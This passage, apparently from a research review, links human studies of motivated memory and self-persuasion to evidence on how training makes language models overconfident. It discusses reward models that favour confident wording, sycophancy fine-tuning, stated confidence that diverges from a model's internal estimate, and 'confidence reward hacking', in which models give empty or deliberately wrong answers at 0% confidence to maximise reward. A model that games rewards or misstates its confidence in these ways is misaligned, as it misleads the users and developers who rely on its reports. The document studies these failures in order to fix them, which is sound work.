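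Managers in the middle of the ranking mostly remembered a better rank than they had achieved, whereas ordinary forgetting should produce errors in both directions. Those at the top remembered their rank accurately. On average, managers remembered finishing more than 30 places higher than they had, in a ranking of well over 200.

Managers who remembered a better second quarter also predicted a better fourth quarter, even after the researchers allowed for their actual results. A flattering memory may have made them optimistic, or managers who had forgotten their rank may have guessed a high one because they already had a high opinion of themselves. The study cannot separate the two explanations because the researchers did not randomly assign what managers remembered.

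Both biases appeared despite payment. But because every manager could earn money for both answers, the study can't show whether payment reduced either bias or moved it from one answer to the other. The $1.50 for recall was also small. A larger payment could have made managers think harder, but it could not have led them to look up the ranking, because they had to answer on the spot without their phones.

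*Why are investors so cocky?*, an article in The Conversation, describes research that found a similar bias in about 900 stock investors. They remembered their past investments as better than they had been, which made them overconfident about future returns. Most investors could check their records, but those who feel sure they did well have little reason to.

### Arguing for an assigned side

People who have to persuade others may also persuade themselves. In Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele describe an experiment in which participants bet on their own performance in an intellectual test, so overconfidence would cost them money. Learning that they could also earn money by persuading others that they had done well raised some participants' confidence by about 6 percentage points. Greater confidence made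 people more persuasive, both in what they said and how they came across.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested whether the effect also occurs among experts outside the laboratory. They surveyed 473 participants in four international debating competitions. In each round, the organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, and randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do research.

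Just before the debate, the researchers asked each debater for two probabilities. The first was the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side was true, for example that more than 35% of British people in a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's open borders. The second was the probability that the side supporting the motion would win most of the parallel debates, excluding the debater's own room so that the answer measured confidence in the case rather than in the speaker. Under the binarized scoring rule, accurate beliefs improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

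When a factual statement helped the case for the motion, supporters of the motion gave it a probability about 7 points higher than opponents did. Supporters were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. Debaters were assigned sides at random, so their earlier opinions cannot explain these differences. The payment rule probably does not explain them either, because it pulls answers towards 50%, which would tend to make the two sides look more alike.

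At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize at random:

| Gap between the two sides before the debate | €5 prize | €50 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful factual statements | 7.5 points | 8.1 points |
| Confidence that the supporting side would win elsewhere | 9.0 points | 5.0 points |

Neither change was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise enough that the larger prize could have cut either gap by more than half. The incentive to be accurate was also much smaller than €50. Compared with the judges, who answered the same questions without a side to defend, the debaters' biased answers cost them about 19 cents on average with the small prize and €2 with the large one.

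After an hour of hearing the other side, debaters could list more arguments for it than before, but the two sides' factual beliefs were still 5 points apart, and most of that gap remained the next day. The gap was only about half as large among more experienced debaters as among less experienced ones, but the more experienced debaters were just as biased in their confidence about other debates.

Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. People may have judged the case by the arguments they had just prepared, without allowing for having looked mainly on one side. They could make that mistake without wanting to believe anything in particular. The mistake could still be useful, since speakers whose beliefs happened to match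 their assigned side scored slightly higher, although this evidence is weak.

Judges at the same competitions, who were the debaters' peers, predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, somewhat larger than the actual 7.8 points at those events. Unlike many people who start from an anchor, experienced debaters could probably have worked out which way to correct. The gap remained, which suggests that people recognize a bias in others more easily than they correct it in themselves.

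Unlike Thaler's senders, debaters did not know the answers, and the reward for being convincing seems to have changed what they believed. But the results do not show relocation, because everyone could earn some money for accuracy. The reward for persuasion biased a judgement that people were also paid to get right.

### Paying for one judgement and measuring another

Four experiments or sets of experiments on political beliefs include the comparison of unpaid judgements that a test of relocation needs:

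| Study | Paid judgement | Unpaid judgement | Effect of payment on the unpaid judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Sood | What a study of gun laws found | How good the study was | More biased |
| Rathje and colleagues | Whether headlines were accurate | Which headlines to share | Slightly more accurate |
| Peterson and Iyengar, 2021 | Political facts | Which information to look for | No change |
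| Peterson and Iyengar, COVID-19 survey | Facts about the virus and politics | Which report to read | No significant change |

Only Khanna and Sood found relocation, and the harsher verdicts in their experiment may have expressed protest rather than belief. The other results show that paying for one answer does not generally make related judgements worse. People who want to be accurate about one thing may take the same care with the next, which could explain why people paid to judge headlines accurately also became slightly more careful about sharing them.

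The type of unpaid judgement may matter. Khanna and Sood's participants rated the study after reporting its result, when criticism could no longer cost them money. Peterson and Iyengar's participants chose a news report before answering, when a more partisan choice could reduce a paid respondent's chance of getting the answer right and earning the money. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether people look for excuses after they have admitted an unwelcome fact. A better test would be to pay people for correctly reporting that unemployment fell, then ask them whether the president deserves the credit, since their answer to the second question would not affect the payment.

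## How training makes language models overconfident

In the experiments on relocation, researchers paid people for one judgement but not for a related one. Similarly, developers often reward a language model's answer but not the accuracy of its confidence in that answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence that later training can make a model's confidence less reliable. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and compared the probability it gave each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The two matched closely after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. They matched much less closely after post-training, the later stage that included RLHF. GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams stayed about the same, so a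 loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain the change.

A year earlier, *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. A model trained with RLHF was not well calibrated, but the researchers could correct this by adjusting its temperature, a setting that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme.

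Later studies report conflicting effects of post-training on calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen3 models of various sizes were better calibrated after post-training. The effect seems to depend on the reward, the type of question and how researchers measure confidence.

### Three measures of confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. If the answer is a single letter, researchers can read this directly. For a longer answer, they multiply the probabilities of its pieces, which can understate the model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 15% of the time. No single wording has a probability above 50%, although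 the model names Paris 95% of the time.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree in meaning. If 35 of 50 answers name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 70%. This takes much more computing.

They can also ask the model to state a number, such as "I am 90% sure". The model produces this number the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match either of the other measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly on another. Users normally see only the text, so they have to rely on the stated number or wording that suggests doubt.

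The confidence number a model states corresponds to a person's stated belief. The probability it assigns to an answer and the agreement among its repeated answers are closer to a held belief, because they measure how the model answers rather than what it reports about its answers. But training can change both measures directly, so they don't necessarily reflect what the model has learned.

### Why pretraining can produce calibration

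Pretraining penalizes a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 70% to one of two answers on a set of similar questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. The model needs this ability because adjusting its confidence in an answer requires adjusting the probability of the first word.

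They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, measuring confidence by the agreement among 50 answers. Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even on mathematics, and small models did about as well as large ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

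Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers using direct preference optimization, was much worse calibrated. Of the two kinds of post-training, only the imitation training uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining. This suggests that the type of reward matters more than whether a model has had post-training, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

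### Rewards for sounding confident

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models, which score the answers in RLHF, favor confidence for its own sake. They attached random confidence scores to pairs of answers. When the two answers were identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 than to the one with a score of 0 to 3, even when the answer was bad.

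RLHF thus resembles Thaler's payment for seeming truthful, although Leng and colleagues tested reward models rather than people. The human rankings used to train reward models rarely include numerical confidence scores, so the models may have learned a general preference for assertive wording and extended it to numbers.

Leng and colleagues tested how this preference affects training by running several versions of RLHF on Llama3-8B. The results below are for multiple-choice questions that the model answered without written reasoning.

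| Version of Llama3-8B | ECE on CommonsenseQA | ECE on SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.208 | 0.093 |
| RLHF, no requests for confidence | 0.173 | 0.068 |
| RLHF, some requests for confidence | 0.222 | 0.096 |
| Same requests, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.027 |

The corrected reward model gave higher scores to high confidence on good answers and to low confidence on bad ones. The last two versions differ only in the reward model, so comparing them gives the best evidence that a reward model's bias toward confidence harms calibration.

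The evidence that ordinary RLHF harms calibration is weaker than Leng and colleagues' summary suggests. On three of their question sets, they compared Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B before and after RLHF, with and without written reasoning. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in six of the twelve comparisons and fell in six. When some training prompts asked for a confidence score, which the reward model could then reward, ECE rose in nine of the twelve.

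ECE can also fall while a model becomes more confident. When Llama3-8B wrote out its reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems, RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which rose from about 98% to nearly 100%. Its calibration would then have improved only because more of its answers were correct.

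### Rewards for correct answers alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids the bias of a reward model, but its simplest reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model states it with 99% or 55% confidence, and a guess can never score worse than "I don't know".

This reward also discourages a model from varying its answers. Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in a group apart, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for 40%. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, it is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. If it always answers A, it is right in 60% of cases. Training therefore pushes it to answer A every time. Its repeated answers to a question then agree 100% of the time, although only 60% of its answers across the group are right.

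Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Their proof shows that a model earns the most under such a reward by putting all its probability on correct responses, whether one or several, although they state that the best strategy is to put it all on one. Certainty about a correct answer becomes overconfidence only when it carries over to questions that the model gets wrong, which Ma and colleagues expect to happen when new questions resemble those in training.

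Their experiments began with models that were already overconfident. On problems from the 2023 and 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, every model in their initial comparison had an ECE above 0.3. ECE depends on how difficult the problems are. When they measured confidence by probability, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of only 0.075 on MATH-500, an easier set.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. The table gives averages over five sets of problems. Its last column measures overconfidence and includes only groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy.

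| Version of Qwen3-8B | Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | Probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| After RLVR | Probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Before RLVR | Stated number | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| After RLVR | Stated number | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes overconfidence worse. Their results support this only when confidence is measured by probability, and even then expected calibration error (ECE) fell. Under the paper's formula, the overconfidence score cannot exceed ECE, but the reported score does after RLVR. The researchers probably averaged over only the overconfident answers. If so, fewer answers were overconfident after RLVR, but those answers were overconfident by a larger amount on average.

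After RLVR, stated confidence was better calibrated on both measures but worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer carried a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 61% to 53%, where 50% would mean that stated confidence did not distinguish them at all. For confidence measured by probability, the figure fell from 80% to 75%.

Developers could add a penalty for miscalibration to the reward, but Ma and colleagues argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration then interfere with each other. A model tends to be more confident when it is right, so an update that makes correct answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, while an overconfident model needs to become less confident. Their remedy, called DCPO, has the model write its answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness then trains only the answer,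 and a separate reward for calibration trains only the stated confidence.

DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, about the same as ordinary RLVR, with an ECE of 0.128. A method that adds a Brier penalty to a single reward had a similar ECE of 0.139 but only 56.5% accuracy.

The calibration reward in DCPO is not a proper scoring rule, although Ma and colleagues' proof for their approach assumes one. The reward penalizes the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target. That target is halfway between the model's success rate on the problem and the result of the particular attempt (1 or 0). If the model solves a problem 70% of the time, the target is 85% for a correct attempt and 35% for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell its correct attempts from its wrong ones has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, but only 0.15 if it states 85%. The reward therefore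 favors overstated confidence, although the low ECE shows that the method can work well anyway.

### Random outcomes and the update formula

Even a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced one such distortion to GRPO. The algorithm has the model produce several responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division puts easy and hard questions on a common scale, but it also removes information about how bad a mistake was.

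Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 70% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the penalties are:

| Outcome | Chance | Penalty for 70% | Penalty for 90% | Normalized reward for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.01 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | 0.49 | 0.81 | −1 |

The honest forecast has the lower average penalty, 0.21 against 0.25, because the 90% forecast is penalized heavily when the event does not happen. After the division, the better forecast in each pair gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, regardless of how much their penalties differ. The 90% forecast is the better one 70% of the time, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes the model more likely to give it.

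Bereket and Leskovec tested this with a logarithmic score, which is also proper. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. They also trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether turning down a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
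|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |

Two other common algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation also produced well-calibrated forecasts. Since the reward was the same throughout, the update formula must have caused the overconfidence. Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

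The human studies contain a rough parallel. Danz and colleagues found that seeing the details of a sound payment rule led people to misreport, though their reports moved towards 50% rather than the extremes. In both cases, a proof that honesty earns the best average score did not guarantee honest reports.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

RLHF can also make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with users who are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether this harms calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. The model then answered 1,000 ordinary MMLU questions, and Sahoo measured its confidence by the probability of the answer letter.

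ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the result does not justify the word "collapse" in the title. Training on correct answers to trivia questions gave an ECE of 0.099.

The experiment does not show that sycophancy is harmless, either. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of the three prompts checked, and the reward may have been too weak to change this habit much. The test questions also included no user opinions, so they could not show whether the model becomes more confident when a user agrees with it. Because training rewarded confident wording as well as agreement, a larger effect would have been hard to attribute to sycophancy.

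Another experiment suggests that the conversational format contributes to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examined whether post-trained models are miscalibrated in general or only when they act as the assistant in a chat. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

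### Why studies of base models disagree

Ma and colleagues found severe overconfidence in what they call base models, while both OpenAI and Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration before post-training. These findings conflict partly because the researchers use "base model" differently. Nakkiran and colleagues use it for models that have only been through pretraining, while Ma and colleagues use it for any model at the start of their own training, including Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already post-trained.

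The tasks also differ in length, since a multiple-choice question requires only a letter, whereas a competition problem may take pages of reasoning. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues requires a model to predict its answer before it starts writing, which is plausible for the capital of France but not for a hard algebra problem. In their experiments, pretrained models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but not when they reasoned first.

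However, the pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave a different answer. If 30 of 50 attempts give the right answer and the rest are scattered, agreement is only 60% even though the most common answer is correct. Written reasoning can therefore worsen calibration without any reward, but it does not by itself explain overconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition problems, which fits what Ma and colleagues found.

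The Qwen3 results in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* are harder to reconcile with the rest, because post-training improved calibration on all three measures of confidence. Perhaps a pretrained model has too little practice in following instructions to rate its own answers well, but this would not explain the improvement in measures that do not rely on such instructions. The results are at least good evidence that post-training does not always harm calibration.

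### The internal estimate and the stated number

An overconfident model may have no good estimate of its accuracy, or it may have one that its answers don't reflect. Researchers look for such an estimate with a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be correct.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted a probe to the activity of Qwen3-14B between finishing its reasoning and answering. They fitted the probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and tested it on new questions from four sets.

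| Question set | Correct answers | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's internal activity evidently contains information that is missing from its stated confidence. But the researchers had to fit the probe to questions whose answers they knew in order to turn that activity into a probability, so the probe does not simply read out a belief. On mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. It was also much better at identifying questions that the model tended to get right than at picking out the right answer from several attempts at the same question.

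*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in a model that forecasts events. Forecasts to which the model gave a 93% probability were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right 44% of the time. A probe reduced the expected calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044. The stated probabilities separated right from wrong forecasts about as well as the probe did, so their main fault was poor calibration.

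If a model has a good internal estimate, it should be possible to train its stated confidence to match. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence in the model's written answers with the probe's estimate, then trained the pretrained version of the model on the edited text. In one example, the original model named York as a European City of Culture with 85% confidence. The correct answer was Glasgow, and the probe's estimate was 66%. On question sets other than TriviaQA, the newly trained model's average ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original. Training on the unedited text brought little improvement.

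*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) improved calibration by a factor of four to seven without further training. The researchers read an estimate of accuracy from the model's internal activity and altered that activity while the model was answering, so that its stated confidence would match the estimate.

Researchers can also correct a model's confidence by using a second model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model to guide adjustments to GPT-4o's confidence, and reduced its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. Because the correction relied on another model, this result is weaker evidence that GPT-4o itself had a good estimate.

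Ma and colleagues take the opposite view, that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations. They trained a separate classifier to predict which answers were correct after RLVR. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it lowered ECE only from 0.370 to 0.363. But the classifier used only the probabilities of the words the model produced, so it could not detect internal information that did not affect those probabilities.

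For factual questions, the probes suggest that much of the damage is in what the model reports. The report is worse than the internal estimate behind it, which is roughly the reverse of masking. For mathematics after RLVR, the evidence is too thin to decide. Xi and colleagues probed models only after training, so their results cannot show whether the internal estimate was better earlier. Fitting probes to the same model before and after RLVR would test this more directly.

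### Calibration of current models

Most of these experiments used open models with between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and developers publish little about the calibration of their leading models. In a 2026 review that they do not claim is exhaustive, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine documents gave results for dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none reported calibration.

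Developers could often report calibration with little extra work, since they already record whether each answer on these tests is correct and would only need to add the model's confidence. Outside researchers can measure a finished model's stated confidence themselves. To find out how post-training changed it, they also need the earlier version, which companies rarely release for their leading models, so OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training is still unusual.

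## Reinforcement learning rewards for calibrated confidence

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, however unsure the model is. The simplest reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers the same way.

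Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the tests developers use to compare models, most of which score answers this way. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini.

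### Penalties for wrong answers

A developer can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

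which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0 |

Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error would create the same incentive.

The right threshold depends on the question, since a mistake about an acronym does less harm than a mistake about how many people an elevator can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. They tried this with four models on SimpleQA, without any further training, so the test resembles offering a person money for accuracy. These are the average scores when an error cost 1 point:

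| Model | Question did not mention the scoring | Question stated the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

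A penalty with one threshold also leaves most of a model's confidence unscored. With a threshold of 75%, a model gets the same reward whether or not it can distinguish an 80% chance of being correct from a 99% chance, because it should answer in both cases.

### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score both the model's answer and its stated confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence.

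| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A model could avoid the Brier penalty altogether by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this does not pay. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The average reward is therefore

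p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence to report is c = p, because that makes the last term zero. An honest report then earns p² on average, so a model earns more by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right. With honest reports, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns 0.

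The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The other training set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. In the table, "Other tasks" are question sets outside the training domain, six for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

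| Training set | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
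| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In the training domains, adding the Brier penalty lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE). Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, also lowered ECE in these domains, because the model got more answers right while remaining almost certain of all of them. Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but in their results it did so only on other tasks.

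The model trained with the Brier penalty also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and that analysis could have caused the improvement. To check this, the researchers told it to skip the analysis, and its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they had the correctness-only model write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward evidently mattered much more than the analysis.

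Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, which favors answering only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. When they then had it answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31. This is only slightly better than the error of a model rewarded for correctness alone, as one would expect, because the reward only teaches a model whether its chance of being correct is above or below 50%.

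A separate model can do nearly as well as RLCR. The researchers trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict which of the correctness-only model's answers were right, and this second model's expected calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other tasks. The disadvantage is that this method requires training and running two large models.

The benefit also varies between models. On HotpotQA, adding the Brier penalty reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar tasks, an ECE above 0.2 is still a large error, and the trained Qwen2.5 model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

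Better calibration can also coincide with worse answers. One variant learned to imitate another model's analyses of uncertainty before starting reinforcement learning on mathematics. On other tasks, it had the lowest ECE, at 0.18, but was only 43.8% accurate. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Telling it not to put arbitrary numbers in answers to non-mathematical questions raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

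### Rewarding only the confidence

Damani and colleagues also tried using the Brier penalty alone as the reward. Training reduced the model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 63% to zero. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made its calibration perfect. In the terms used for people, this is relocation, because the model's confidence judgements, which were rewarded, improved while its answers, which were not, got worse.

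Researchers can prevent this by not letting the reward change the answer. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier penalty only to the written analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the same safeguard with a logarithmic score. The model first answers the question, then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The training algorithm treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. The researchers convert the confidence to a probability c, and the reward is log(c) if the answer is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. They keep c slightly away from 0 and 1, where one mistake would bring an infinite penalty.

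They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and also tested it on medical and commonsense questions:

| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 68.6% | 71.6% |

On TriviaQA, the chance that the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. Uniformly lowering its confidence would not have produced this improvement. The skill only partly carried over to other subjects. On CommonsenseQA, the model also became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its confidence was no closer to its accuracy.

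In tests on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell to between 0.03 and 0.15. Since the method doesn't change the answers, a developer who also wants better answers has to train for them separately.

In forecasting, the question fixes the event the model has to judge, such as a home win, and the model can't make that event less likely by answering badly. A proper scoring rule is therefore enough on its own. The main danger is the training algorithm, since GRPO's division by the standard deviation led to extreme forecasts in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. Turtel and colleagues left out this division when they used reinforcement learning to train models to predict future events, and Damani and colleagues followed their example.

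### When a deliberate error pays

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study what they call confidence reward hacking, in which a model answers wrongly on purpose, with low stated confidence, because that earns more reward than an honest attempt. The model does not need to plan this, because training makes wrong answers with 0% confidence more common if they score higher than honest attempts.

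When accuracy falls to zero, developers will notice. But hacking can also affect only some questions, even when the reward includes a point for correctness. Suppose a developer multiplies the Brier penalty by k to give calibration more weight. A right answer then earns 1 − k(1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −kc². An honest attempt with a chance p of success earns on average

p − kp(1 − p).

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberate error at 0% confidence |
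|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

When k is 1, the formula reduces to p², so an honest attempt with any chance of success earns a positive reward on average. When k is 2 and the chance of success is 30%, correctness earns 0.3 points on average, but the calibration penalty subtracts 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 points even if the model states exactly 30%. The attempt therefore loses 0.12 points on average, while a deliberate error loses nothing. The reward is still proper, because for any given answer the honest confidence is the best one to state, but it makes some honest attempts worth less than no attempt.

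Tan and colleagues give a simple test for this fault. If a model reports its confidence honestly, a slightly better chance of success changes its average reward in proportion to the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers at that confidence. This difference is smallest near 0% confidence, so if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, trying harder never lowers the average reward. With the Brier penalty, a right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward passes the test only if k is at most 1.

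A logarithmic penalty can favor a deliberate error over an honest attempt, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the model's stated confidence approaches zero. If a right answer earns 1 + ln(c) and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, an honest attempt earns more on average than a deliberate error only when it is more than about 65% likely to be right.

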